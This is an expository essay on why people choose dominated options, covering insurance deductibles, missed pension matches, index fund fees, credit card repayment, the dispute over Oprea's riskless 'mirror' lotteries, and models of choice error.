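Liu and Sydnor suggest that employers offer plans nobody should want mainly because they base the price of each plan on the average cost of the people in it. Healthier employees tend to choose high deductibles, which leaves the low-deductible plan with the people who have the largest bills. At firms where the deductibles were about $1,000 apart, the low-deductible plan would have saved a typical employee $407 a year in medical costs, but its total premium was $952 higher. Employers contributed nearly the same amount to both plans, so employees paid the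 difference themselves.

Some employers also deliberately favour the high-deductible plan, perhaps hoping that employees will shop around for cheaper care. When Liu and Sydnor recalculated the costs as if no employer contributed more to that plan than to the other, 45% of the cases in which it was always cheaper disappeared. Pricing by average cost fits the remaining 55% well.

This pricing also explains why the sensible rule of matching a deductible to one's health can go wrong. People who follow it sort themselves into a healthy group and an unhealthy one, and the difference in cost between the groups makes the low-deductible plan a bad buy even for the unhealthy. If everyone moved to the high-deductible plan, employers would probably make it less attractive, but a single employee can still gain by switching.

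### Missed contributions, dear index funds and cheap debt

Many US employers add money to what their employees save for retirement, for example 50 cents for each dollar up to a limit. An employee who saves too little to get the full match is turning down part of their pay. This isn't necessarily a dominated choice for a young employee, who may need the money before they can withdraw it without a penalty. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011) therefore studied employees over 59½ at seven companies, who could withdraw their savings at any time without penalty and had full rights to the employer's contributions. With a 50% match, an employee like this could put in $1,000, take it out again and be $500 richer.

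At the average company, 36% of these employees failed to collect the full employer match, giving up an average of 1.6% of their annual pay, or $507. Choi and colleagues told employees about the money available from the match, but this did not reliably raise their contributions, which suggests that ignorance of the match was not the main problem.

Bhargava and Conell-Price (2020), in *Serenity Now*, tested other causes in an experiment with employees who could join or add to a workplace retirement plan. Neither simplifying enrolment nor explaining the match increased saving, and few employees thought that enrolling was much trouble. But a $10 gift card led a significant share of employees to save more, although the match was worth far more than $10. The researchers attribute this to a focus on the present, since the card arrived soon and the match would pay off years later. In an earlier draft,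 they also report that some employees wrongly believed they were already in the plan, and that these employees joined at high rates once they had checked.

Index funds are another case. Funds that track the same list of shares hold nearly the same investments, so for an investor who wants only the return, the one with the lowest fees comes close to dominating the rest. The economists Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson found 85 US funds that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large companies, in 2000. Their annual fees ranged from about 0.1% to 2.7%, or $10 to $270 on a $10,000 investment. Investors might be paying for advice or better service, so Choi, Laibson and Madrian ran an experiment in which a fund could offer neither. They asked people to divide $10,000 among four S&P 500 funds and paid them according to the returns. Most people did not minimize fees, even when the researchers gave them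 the fees so that they didn't have to search. They focused more on each fund's return since its launch, which mostly reflected when the fund had started.

Credit cards allow a stricter test, because the best choice doesn't depend on how patient or cautious a person is. If someone owes money on two cards and has decided how much to repay this month, the cheapest split is to make the minimum payment on both and put the rest toward the card with the higher interest rate until it is cleared. *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2018) compared this rule with the repayments of UK cardholders, using two years of records for 1.4 million people.

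The interest rates on people's two cards differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, so moving £100 of repayments to the card with the higher rate would save about £6.30 over a year. To minimise interest, people should have put 97.1% of their payments above the minimum on that card. They put 51.5% there, about what they would have done if they had ignored interest rates. For 85% of them, the best choice was to put the entire excess on the higher-rate card, but only 10% did so.

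People don't seem to weigh the savings against the effort of comparing rates when they divide repayments between credit cards. Gathergood and colleagues found that they misdirected the same share of their payments even when the rates were as much as 15 percentage points apart, and even when they were repaying as much as £800 in a month. They also did no better after holding their cards for longer.

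Many people seem instead to split their repayments in proportion to their balances, regardless of interest rates. Someone who owes £2,000 on one card and £1,000 on the other and has £300 to repay pays £200 on the first and £100 on the second. This balance-matching rule best described about half of the monthly repayments. People may match balances because card statements display them prominently. The rule is quick to apply and pays down both debts, and the extra interest is easy to miss because no statement shows what a different split would have cost.

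### Whether the same people make several of these mistakes

Leive and colleagues examined the records of 16,096 university employees from 2014 to 2017 and found that those who made mistakes with their health insurance also tended to make mistakes with their pension. The opposite pattern would be expected if studying insurance closely left people no time for their pension. In 2015, an employee with a spouse paid $2,904 a year for the plan with the highest premium and $360 for the cheapest. The university also paid $1,500 into an account for anyone in the cheapest plan, whose yearly limit on medical costs was only $2,000 higher. For nearly all employees, the cheapest plan second-order dominated the others, but only 6% chose it.

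Among employees who chose a dominated plan, 36% also missed the employer's retirement contributions, compared with 28% of the rest. Among those over 59½, the figures were 33% and 18%. The link held at ten other universities. Just over a third of all employees made both choices, and they lost more than $7,000 in retirement savings over four years, assuming they would otherwise have saved the difference in insurance costs. The lowest-paid were by far the most likely to make both choices. Over 60% of those earning less than $40,000 did, compared with 9% of those earning more than $120,000.

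The link is of limited use for predicting who will make pension mistakes, because 94% of people choose a dominated health plan, but it does help rule out causes. People who care too much about the present would be expected to skip pension contributions, but also to take the health plan with the lowest premium, to keep as much of this month's pay as possible. Fewer than 2% of employees chose that combination. A focus on the present may therefore explain some of the missed contributions, as Bhargava and Conell-Price argue, but it can't explain why people chose expensive health plans.

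In 2023 Leive and colleagues asked employees whether money in the medical savings account carries over to the next year, how much the university pays into it, and whether the university matches retirement savings. More than 40% of those who got all three questions wrong had chosen a dominated plan and made no extra retirement savings, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got all three right. General financial literacy, measured by questions on compound interest, inflation and spreading risk, mattered less than knowing these particular facts.

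The gap between 40% and 1% probably overstates the effect of knowledge. People who have a medical savings account learn how it works by using it, so they may have made the better choice before they understood the account. The bar graph is stronger evidence that understanding matters, because who saw it first was random, but its effect was much smaller.

Participants could also earn extra money by answering harder questions about benefits. A higher payment made them 30% more likely to try, so attention responds to money, at least in a survey. Lower-paid employees were more willing to try than others but answered correctly less often, which makes it hard to blame their worse choices on laziness.

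### Cash flow, switching costs and the dislike of deductibles

A high-deductible plan may cost less over the year and still be hard to afford in January. Someone with no savings might prefer a known monthly premium to a sudden bill for $1,000. But this justifies paying $630 more in premiums only if borrowing is very expensive. If a person in the high-deductible plan fell ill at the start of the year and had to borrow the extra $500 at 30% interest, the $52.50 a month they save in premiums would clear the debt in about eleven months and leave them about $50 better off. The low-deductible plan is easier to justify for people who can't borrow at all and might go without treatment.

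Leive and colleagues estimated from a simulation that having to borrow at high interest rates could explain 5 to 10% of the choices of dominated health plans at their university. Employees who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency were more than twice as likely to make both mistakes. But this link was half as strong among employees with similar financial literacy and knowledge of their benefits. Some employees worried about cash evidently did not know that the employer's payments would help cover their bills.

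Switching costs could explain why people stay in a plan that has become dominated. Benjamin Handel studied a firm where new prices had made one plan worse than another in every case, and most of the employees already in it stayed. Switching costs don't explain most of the dominated choices at the university, however, because new employees had to choose a plan anyway and over 90% of them still chose a dominated one. They were only about 4 percentage points more likely than existing employees to choose the best plan.

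Managing a medical savings account also takes time and effort. Liu and Sydnor subtracted two estimates of this cost, which Handel and Jonathan Kolstad had made earlier at another firm, from the high-deductible plan's savings. With a cost of about $78 a year, the high-deductible plan was still always cheaper at 31% of firms. With a cost of about $1,110, it was always cheaper at only 4%. Few people would need $1,110 to do a few hours of paperwork, so the higher estimate probably includes confusion about how the accounts work. If so, subtracting all of it treats some of that confusion as a real cost of the plan.

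The dislike of deductibles is harder to dismiss. Many of the university employees who chose a dominated plan from the table chose one again from the graph. These people were more likely to say they would pay a higher premium to avoid deciding, each time they needed care, whether it was worth the money. A planned premium may also hurt less than an unexpected bill, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's insurance example. Such people are paying for peace of mind, and if they know how much extra it costs them, their plan is dominated only financially.

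That can't be true of everyone who avoided the cheapest plan. By 2023 just over half of the university's employees were in it, up from 8.4% in 2017. The largest premium increase had been for the most expensive plan, and the university had added a second online tool for comparing plans and published graphs of what each would cost in a bad year. We can't tell from the records how much of the change was due to the prices and how much to the explanations. But the most expensive plan already cost thousands of dollars more than the cheapest in 2015, when hardly anyone chose the cheapest.

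## When a dominated choice is a mistake

Some of the university employees who paid more for a low deductible may have been buying peace of mind, while others didn't know how the medical savings account worked. Both groups chose dominated plans, so the choice alone doesn't show who made a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It calls a choice improvable if an adviser with the same information, full knowledge of what the person wants and perfect ability to calculate would choose differently. The paper prefers this word to "mistake" because a shortcut can be worth taking. Someone who loses 10p by considering two decisions separately may have saved effort worth more than 10p, but the choice is still improvable because the adviser would have avoided the loss.

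In this framework, a person tries to solve

max u(F(· | x, I)) over all options x in X.

X is the set of options. F(· | x, I) is the probability distribution of everything the person cares about if they choose x, given the information I, and u ranks these distributions by what the person really wants. Three things can go wrong:

- The person misunderstands the problem, by overlooking options or getting their consequences wrong (characterization failure).
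- The person judges by the wrong aims, using some other ranking v in place of u (judgment failure).
- The person understands the options and has the right aims, but doesn't find or choose the best option (optimization failure).

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a judgment failure. Suppose someone has a lot of sugary drinks. If we show that they don't know the health risks, we have found a misunderstanding of the consequences rather than a failure of judgment. If they know all the risks and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact can prove them wrong.

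Suppose that u always ranks a dominating option higher. Then a person who understands the options and finds the best one will never choose a dominated option. Someone who does choose one has either misunderstood the options or failed to optimize, but the choice alone doesn't show which. Most people who chose G− misunderstood the options, because they thought it offered the better chances. An employee who understands health plans but compares only the first ten on a long list fails to optimize.

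But u ranks whole distributions, and the framework doesn't require it to obey dominance. Someone who dreads disappointment may prefer no ticket to a small chance of a prize, and so choose a dominated option without any of the three failures. A dominated choice therefore proves an error only if we already know that the person wants more money and that nothing else they care about differs between the options. One way to make sure of this is to remove the risk, which leaves nothing to fear or be disappointed about.

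### Valuing lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the person received the contents of one box chosen at random, which gave them a 10% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror of the lottery, the person received the total from all the boxes divided by 100, which was always $2.50.

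People valued the boxes by working down a list of choices between the boxes and a sure amount that rose in $1 steps. The row where they switched to the sure amount showed what they thought the boxes were worth. Any switching point for the lottery might reflect a taste for risk, but the mirror involves no risk, so only a switch between $2 and $3 is correct. Switching anywhere else means choosing less money over more. Someone who values the mirror at $6 turns down a sure $5 to keep it, giving up $2.50, and someone who values it at $1 takes a sure $2 instead, giving up 50 cents.

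With lotteries, people usually value a small chance of a gain above its average payoff and a large chance below it, and they do the opposite with losses. Prospect theory attributes this fourfold pattern to probability weighting. But among the 184 people in Oprea's main experiment, the pattern was on average 97% as strong for mirrors, which involve no probabilities, as for lotteries.

People also showed something like loss aversion. In one task, half the boxes held a loss of $10, the other half held a gain that rose from row to row, and the alternative was a sure $0. The mirror of this set pays a positive amount as soon as the gain exceeds $10. With a gain of $14, for example, it pays a guaranteed $2. Yet people tended to require a gain larger than $10 before they gave up the sure $0, and this tendency was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

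The same people tended to show the patterns with both lotteries and mirrors (the correlation was 0.62), and 75% reported using the same or mostly similar strategies in both. Only 14% showed the patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic much easier but changed the results little, so Oprea doubted that arithmetic was the obstacle and suggested that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly. Students with five times the stakes did somewhat better. Their fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and their loss aversion was 54% as strong.

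Oprea concluded that much of what economists interpret as attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value. If so, a government that wants to respect people's preferences shouldn't accommodate these mistakes.

### The dispute over the mirrors

In early 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that many participants had been confused. Simonsohn described their results on the blog Data Colada. Participants had been asked for the chances of receiving $16, $8, $4 and nothing from a set of 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 empty ones, once under each rule. The correct answers were a 50% chance each of $16 and nothing for the lottery, and a certain $8 for the mirror. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuation of a mirror was the amount it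 paid, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants also broke dominance in their valuations, for instance by valuing 10 boxes of $25 more highly than 90 boxes of $25. The rate in earlier studies was about 3%. Even among Oprea's participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% broke dominance, a higher rate than in any of the earlier studies.

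Confusion could produce the fourfold pattern in two ways. Some people may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries and valued them as lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random. If people pick any amount between $0 and $25 with equal probability, their answers average $12.50 for every set. That is $10 too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and $10 too little for one worth $22.50, so guessing alone makes people seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Simonsohn calls this regression to the mean.

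Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to the use of medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean value given to mirrors in every task still differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries. About three-quarters of these people's valuation errors went in that direction, and their lottery and mirror values were about as strongly correlated as in the full sample. Among people who made only one or two comprehension errors, even the median mirror value followed the pattern.

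In the reply, Oprea also disputed what the comprehension questions measured. The questions were meant to teach. People had to correct each wrong answer before going on, had no incentive to get it right first time, and made less than half as many errors on the last mirror question as on the first. Fewer than half of all the mirror errors were consistent with mistaking the mirror for a lottery. People who made more errors also showed the patterns more strongly with lotteries, where that confusion can't be the reason. Oprea therefore took the errors as a sign of low effort, which one would expect if people find these valuations hard.

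These points don't refute the argument about guessing. A minority of guessers would pull the mean towards the middle of the scale without moving the median, and the careful quarter's mirror values fit that pattern. Most guesses would also err in the predicted direction, because someone picking at random between $0 and $25 overvalues 10 boxes 90% of the time and 25 boxes 75% of the time. People who guess about lotteries probably guess about mirrors too, which would produce a correlation between the two sets of values. Oprea can answer that people guess to avoid a hard valuation. But then it matters whether people guessed as much in the older experiments that made prospect theory famous, and the gap between 21% and 3% suggests that they did not.

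Wu also ran an experiment with simple choices between two options, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. Guessing pushes such choices towards an even split, so it can't create the fourfold pattern. According to Data Colada, people gambled more readily on unlikely gains than on likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not when they faced mirrors. Only about half took the 10% chance, so the results didn't fit prospect theory perfectly. In contrast to Wu, Ferdinand Vieider had earlier reported that people choose between mirrors almost exactly as they choose between lotteries.

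The next objection, in April 2025, was to Oprea's logic. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepted that people can show the patterns without risk but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had derived the theory from general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature against what they are used to. They had also written that its departures from expected utility lead to unacceptable consequences. Wakker therefore concluded that finding the same errors in riskless tasks supports the theory.

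Wakker blames much of the confusion on the word "preference". Oprea reserves it for rankings that should count towards a person's welfare, while economists commonly use it for whatever people's choices reveal, sensible or not. Wakker and Oprea largely agree on whether the patterns are errors, but differ on what to do about them. Oprea would leave probability weighting out of welfare analysis, whereas Wakker points out that an analyst who has measured it can correct for it and get closer to what people really want.

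*New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, July 2025) announced a critique of how the mirror experiment elicited values. The critique found that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. These people chose largely at random and accounted for most of the apparent pattern in mirrors, while everyone else gave values much closer to the correct ones. The 55% is far above Simonsohn's 21%, presumably because the two counts use different samples or definitions. Both counts suggest that many mirror values measure confusion about the task, and that anyone using them should first check whether people prefer 90 boxes of $25 to 10.

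### Three ways of diagnosing an error

Bernheim and colleagues addressed the dispute with new experiments in which more than 4,000 people made about 74,000 decisions. They wanted to know whether a researcher can tell a mistake from a preference by checking what people understand, asking how confident they are, or looking for the same pattern in riskless tasks, as Oprea did.

In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. A typical risky task offered a sure amount or a chance of $30, and the sure amount was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time. Other tasks divided both probabilities by five. For example, a choice between a sure $23 and an 80% chance of $30 became a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Expected utility implies that this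 change shouldn't affect the choice, but people usually become more willing to take the riskier option, which economists call the common ratio effect. Neither option dominates the other in any of these tasks.

The riskless tasks looked similar, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. One option always paid more, so choosing the other was a dominated choice.

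To check understanding, two-thirds of the participants had to fill in a table of the probabilities and prizes before each choice. For the risky tasks, they got 11% of the tables wrong. They took the sure amount 75% of the time after a correct table and 67% after a wrong one. The common ratio effect was also larger after correct tables, at 15 percentage points versus 8. By this test, neither caution nor the common ratio effect comes from misunderstanding.

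However, the test misses a lot. In the riskless tasks, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly, so they had written down both amounts and then chosen the smaller one. They may not have trusted their arithmetic. When only one option required a calculation, 68% of these wrong choices were for the option that didn't.

After each choice, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had taken the sure amount in 78% of the choices they rated 50 or higher, but in only 43% of those they rated lower. The common ratio effect also reversed among the less confident choices. If low confidence is a sign of error, then, surprisingly, the risky choices were more likely to be mistakes than the safe ones.

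To find out what low confidence meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for it, such as having used a shortcut or being nearly indifferent. For half of the risky choices, the top reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which can be true even of a gamble that was right to take. Doubt about the quality of the decision was among the top reasons for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of riskless ones. When the question was worded more precisely, the share for risky choices rose to 38%, but most people still gave reasons unrelated to error.

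Looking for matching patterns led to the opposite conclusion about caution, at least at first. When people filled in the tables only after making all their choices, they favoured the sure amount in risky tasks and the corresponding option in riskless ones. But the match faded as Bernheim and colleagues made it clearer which tasks were riskless. The table shows the share of people choosing the sure amount, or the option that stood in its place, along with the share of riskless choices that were wrong:

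| | Risky tasks | Riskless tasks | Wrong riskless choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 20% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |

The tables show that in 12% of riskless tasks, people described at least one option as risky. In those tasks they chose the option that stood in for the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks. Many of the matching choices therefore came from people who thought they were facing a lottery and applied their ordinary caution to it. Their mistake was to misunderstand the riskless task, which doesn't show that caution is a mistake when the risk is real.

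This bears on Oprea's reply. If errors on comprehension questions only reflect low effort, people who make none should also be less prone to the usual patterns with real lotteries. In the experiment that used Oprea's format, people who made no errors were slightly more cautious than the others in risky tasks (81% against 75%) but showed no such tendency in riskless ones (49% against 58%). In the main experiment, people who got a question about riskless tasks wrong were also more likely to misread those tasks later, even after seeing the right answer.

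I don't think this settles the matter. Bernheim and colleagues studied caution and the common ratio effect in simple choices, while Oprea's main results concern the fourfold pattern and loss aversion in valuations. Even with Bernheim and colleagues' reminder, people using Oprea's format still chose the smaller of two certain amounts 27% of the time, although their errors were no longer strongly biased in either direction. So people do make many dominated choices when they have to work out the amounts, but those errors are poor evidence about why the same people avoid gambles.

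### Asking people whether they accept dominance

A more direct approach is to explain the rule to people, show them where they broke it and let them decide whether to change their choice or reject the rule. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in 2022 with several axioms of choice under risk. Between 82% and 90% of their participants endorsed each of the standard axioms. When people's choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, nearly four times as many changed their choices as withdrew their endorsement. This suggests that most violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

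*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several criticisms of that experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the standard axioms alongside their opposites and some meaningless rules, which may have made the standard ones look better. They told people that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, which may have pushed them to comply. They also offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, which left out anyone who had rejected the axiom from the start.

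Herweg and colleagues changed all three features. At a laboratory in Bonn, 237 people saw four standard axioms, described neutrally as "choice assistants", and could let each one make a real choice for them. They then chose between lotteries themselves, and finally reviewed their decisions on each axiom whether or not they had broken it. One of the problems that tested first-order dominance depended on a random number from 1 to 100:

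| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 only a 58% chance, so Lottery 1 dominates. But if the number drawn is above 80, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take Lottery 2.

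At the start, 82.7% let the dominance rule choose for them, more than for any other axiom. Even so, 52.3% chose a dominated lottery in at least one of two problems, and those who had endorsed the rule did so just as often as those who hadn't. When people reviewed their decisions, their behaviour divided as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of the 237 people |
|---|---|
| Never chose a dominated lottery | 48% |
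| Corrected their choices and endorsed the rule | 17% |
| Kept a dominated choice and rejected the rule | 14% |
| Gave mixed answers, such as endorsing the rule but still breaking it | 21% |

Excluding mixed answers, 45% of the dominance violations were intentional and 55% were mistakes, a difference that could be due to chance. For the other three axioms, intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes. Among people who had endorsed dominance at the start, only 13% of the clear-cut dominance violations were intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only such people, which helps explain why they found so many mistakes.

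Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, in increasing order, and none of them chose a dominated one. The lists made the dominance easy to see, but they also removed the grounds for regret by not showing what the other lottery would have paid on the same number. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people who chose dominated lotteries had missed the dominance or had seen it and cared more about regret. The revisions are better evidence, although some people may have kept their answers only because changing them took effort.

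Regret can't excuse every violation, since it gives no reason to choose a dominated lottery when the two lotteries are drawn separately. The Bonn results show that some people knowingly give up a better chance of money when they have a reason to, but not that the people who chose G− had such a reason.

### Disliking complexity itself

People may also pay to avoid a complicated lottery. Several recent theories treat this dislike of complexity as part of a person's preferences, so rejecting a better but more complex lottery is not necessarily a mistake. The theories measure complexity differently. Indira Puri's model subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of possible prizes, while Lasse Mononen's uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the prizes. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) also considers how far apart the prizes are.

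Principi treats a sure outcome as the simplest kind of lottery and measures how far any other lottery is from the nearest sure outcome:

C(p) = the smallest value, over all outcomes x, of Σ pᵢ·d(x, yᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability of prize yᵢ, and d(x, yᵢ) is how different x and yᵢ seem to the person. If d is the difference in dollars, the nearest sure outcome is the median prize and C is the average distance from it. An even chance of winning or losing $100 then has a complexity of 100. A lottery with a hundred equally likely payoffs between −50 cents and 50 cents has a complexity of only about 0.25, although it would be the more complex of the two if complexity were measured by the number of prizes or by entropy.

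The value of a lottery is its expected utility minus a charge for complexity:

V(p) = E[u] − λ·C(p),

where λ is positive for people who dislike complexity and negative for people who like it. Principi proves that such a person respects first-order dominance exactly when

u(x) − u(y) ≥ |λ|·d(x, y) whenever x is better than y.

The utility gained by moving to a better prize must be at least as large as the greatest complexity charge the move could add. If utility and distance are both measured in dollars, λ must lie between −1 and 1.

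Suppose a person can choose between a sure $10 and a gamble with a 98% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $30. The gamble averages $10.40 and has a complexity of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the gamble is worth 10.4 − 0.2 = 10.2, so the person takes it. With λ = 2, it is worth 10.4 − 0.8 = 9.6, so the person prefers the sure $10, even though the gamble always pays at least that much.

Dominance violations arise more easily if people penalize a lottery for each additional prize. Suppose one lottery gives a 10% chance of $100, and another gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $101. The second is better by 5 cents on average but has one more possible prize, so a person who would pay more than 5 cents to avoid an extra prize chooses the first. Any such penalty, however small, leads to some violations, because some improvements are smaller than the penalty. In Principi's model, moving a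 prize by one dollar adds only a little complexity, and someone with λ below 1 still takes the better lottery. Bernheim and Sprenger found that people value a lottery less when one prize is split into two slightly different ones, which fits a penalty per prize better.

However, none of these models explains the choice of G−. G+ and G− have three prizes each, so a penalty per prize affects them equally. G− has higher entropy because its probability is spread more evenly. Principi's measure, with distances in dollars, is 8.3 for G+ and 8.7 for G−. Someone who dislikes complexity therefore has no reason to prefer G− on any of these measures, and has an extra reason to avoid it on the last two.

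When a dislike of complexity explains a violation, the choice may still not reflect what the person wants. They may dislike owning a complicated lottery, or only the work of evaluating it. Bernheim and colleagues' imaginary adviser helps separate the two. Suppose the adviser tells the person who took the sure $10 that the gamble always pays at least as much and sometimes pays $20 more. If the person then switches, they were avoiding the effort and could have chosen better, even if the shortcut was sensible. If they understand the comparison and still want the sure $10, the adviser has no grounds to overrule them just because the gamble dominates in money.

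## Modelling people who sometimes choose dominated options

Economists working from a million purchase records and engineers whose software has to choose on people's behalf can't ask each person why they chose a dominated option, so they need a model that predicts when people will do so. The usual approach is to assume that people's utility respects dominance and then add some error to their choices.

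### Three models of error

Suppose that A dominates B and that V(A) and V(B) are their utilities. In the logit model, people tend to choose the option with the higher utility, but less reliably when the utilities are close:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·[V(A) − V(B)])).

The number β measures how sharply people respond to a difference in utility. They choose at random when β is zero and err less often as it grows. Economists have long used this formula, and machine-learning researchers use it under the names softmax and Boltzmann rationality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields arrived at it independently.

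The second model assumes a constant chance of a slip. People take the better option except with probability ε, when they take the other one by accident, so

P(B) = ε.

In the third model, people make no errors but their tastes vary. Each time they choose, they draw a utility function u at random and take the option it ranks higher, so

P(B) = the probability of drawing a u that gives B the higher expected utility.

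If every u rises with money, no u can rank B above A, and P(B) is zero.

To compare the predictions, let V be the average payoff in pounds, β = 1 and ε = 0.13, which is close to the rate of slips that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues estimated. The table gives the share of people who should choose the worse option:

| Choice | Logit | Constant slip | Random preferences | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
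| £10 or £9.90 | 47.5% | 13% | 0% | Not tested |
| £10 or £5 | 0.7% | 13% | 0% | Not tested |
| G+ or G−, merged | 40% | 13% | 0% | 68% |
| G+ or G−, ticket by ticket | 40% | 13% | 0% | 18% |

The logit model goes wrong in the first row. Hardly anyone would take £9.90 over £10, but the model predicts a nearly even split because it accounts for the size of the difference and not for how easy it is to see. Raising β to 50 would cut the predicted share choosing £9.90 from 47.5% to 0.7%, but the model would then predict that almost nobody chooses G−. The slip model goes wrong in the second row, since people should be more careful when £5 is at stake than when 10p is. Random preferences can't explain any of the observed violations.

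None of the three models can produce the 68%, whatever their parameter values. With logit, P(B) is below a half whenever V(A) is higher than V(B) and β is positive. Slips, by definition, happen no more than half the time. Letting people differ doesn't help, because if each person chooses B less than half the time, so does the average.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, studies models in which people choose less consistently between options that are hard to compare, even when one is much better than the other. These models can fit patterns that logit can't, but they still imply that people choose the better option at least half the time. Difficulty alone only moves choices towards an even split, so something else must lead 68% of people to choose G−, the worse lottery.

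### Violation rates in standard tasks

The 68% comes from lotteries designed to produce violations, and the rates in ordinary experiments are much lower. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) compared several tasks that economists use to measure attitudes to risk, using data from 140 students who each completed 56 trials.

In the budget-line task, students divided a budget between a security that pays if X happens and another that pays if Y happens. Suppose that X and Y are equally likely, that the X security costs 0.4 a unit and the Y security 0.6, and that a student with 12 to spend buys 7.5 units of X and 15 of Y. Buying 15 units of X and 7.5 of Y would give the same chances of the same payoffs for only 10.5, leaving 1.5 to spend on more of either security. Williams proves that a bundle is dominated exactly when it contains less of the better-value security,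 meaning one that is at least as likely to pay as the other and costs no more, and is either more likely to pay or cheaper.

In the budget-jar task, students bought the same kind of securities by moving sliders, and in one version they could keep unspent cash. The Holt–Laury list consists of several choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Students who switch back and forth between the two as they go down the list make a dominated set of choices. The experiment also included a version of the list that showed the lotteries as dots on a line.

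| Task | Opportunities | Students | Simulated random preferences | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 13% | 7% | 39% |
| Budget jars, cash could be kept | 1,278 | 10% | 15% | 39% |
| Budget jars, no cash kept | 1,247 | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Holt–Laury list | 280 | 8% | 5% | 90% |
| List shown as dots | 140 | 15% | 9% | 90% |

Most of the students' violations were small. In the budget-line task, many of the dominated choices were only a few dozen pixels from an undominated bundle, and students may have been aiming for equal amounts of both securities. Only about 1% of choices in the budget tasks were major violations by Williams's measure, and 77% of students never committed one. The total number of violations per student ranged from zero (14% of students) to 16 out of 38 (one student).

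The simulated students had random preferences, so it is surprising that they violated dominance at all. In the lists, the reason is probably that the simulation drew a new level of risk aversion for each decision. Each choice then makes sense by itself, but the choices can contradict one another. That can't explain violations in a single purchase. A likelier cause there is that the draws came from a normal distribution, which sometimes gives a negative number. The formula for the best bundle in this experiment is

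ln(x/y) = L/γ,

where x and y are the amounts of the two securities, γ is risk aversion, and L is positive when the X security is better value. If γ is negative, the formula gives a bundle with too little of the better-value security. Someone who actually maximized an increasing utility function would never buy that bundle.

The students committed more violations than the simulations in the budget-line task, but in all three budget tasks they committed fewer major violations than any of the 1,000 simulations. The logit model predicts roughly this pattern of frequent small errors and rare large ones, so it is a reasonable choice for tasks like these. But an analyst who estimated β from these tasks would have no reason to expect that most people choose G−.

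### Adding displays, attention and understanding

A model can predict that most people will choose the worse lottery if it lets a lottery's value depend on how it is displayed. Birnbaum's TAX model values G− above G+ in the merged display and below it in the split one. A logit rule then converts these values into choice probabilities. A β of about 0.044 reproduces the 68% who chose G− in the merged display, but it predicts that 48% will choose G− when the lotteries are lined up ticket by ticket, and only 18% did. TAX therefore doesn't explain why people err so much less when they can see the dominance.

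Tversky and Kahneman's idea that people either detect dominance or compare values suggests a remedy. Let d be the probability that a person notices that one lottery dominates the other, and assume that anyone who notices takes the better one. Then

P(B) = (1 − d)·P_TAX(B).

The formula gives both observed rates with d = 0 for the merged display and d ≈ 0.63 for the ticket-by-ticket one. This match is unimpressive because we chose each value of d after seeing the results. The model would be more useful if it could predict d for a new display. We can use Leland and colleagues' definition of a transparent display to identify when dominance should be easy to see, but not to predict how many people will see it.

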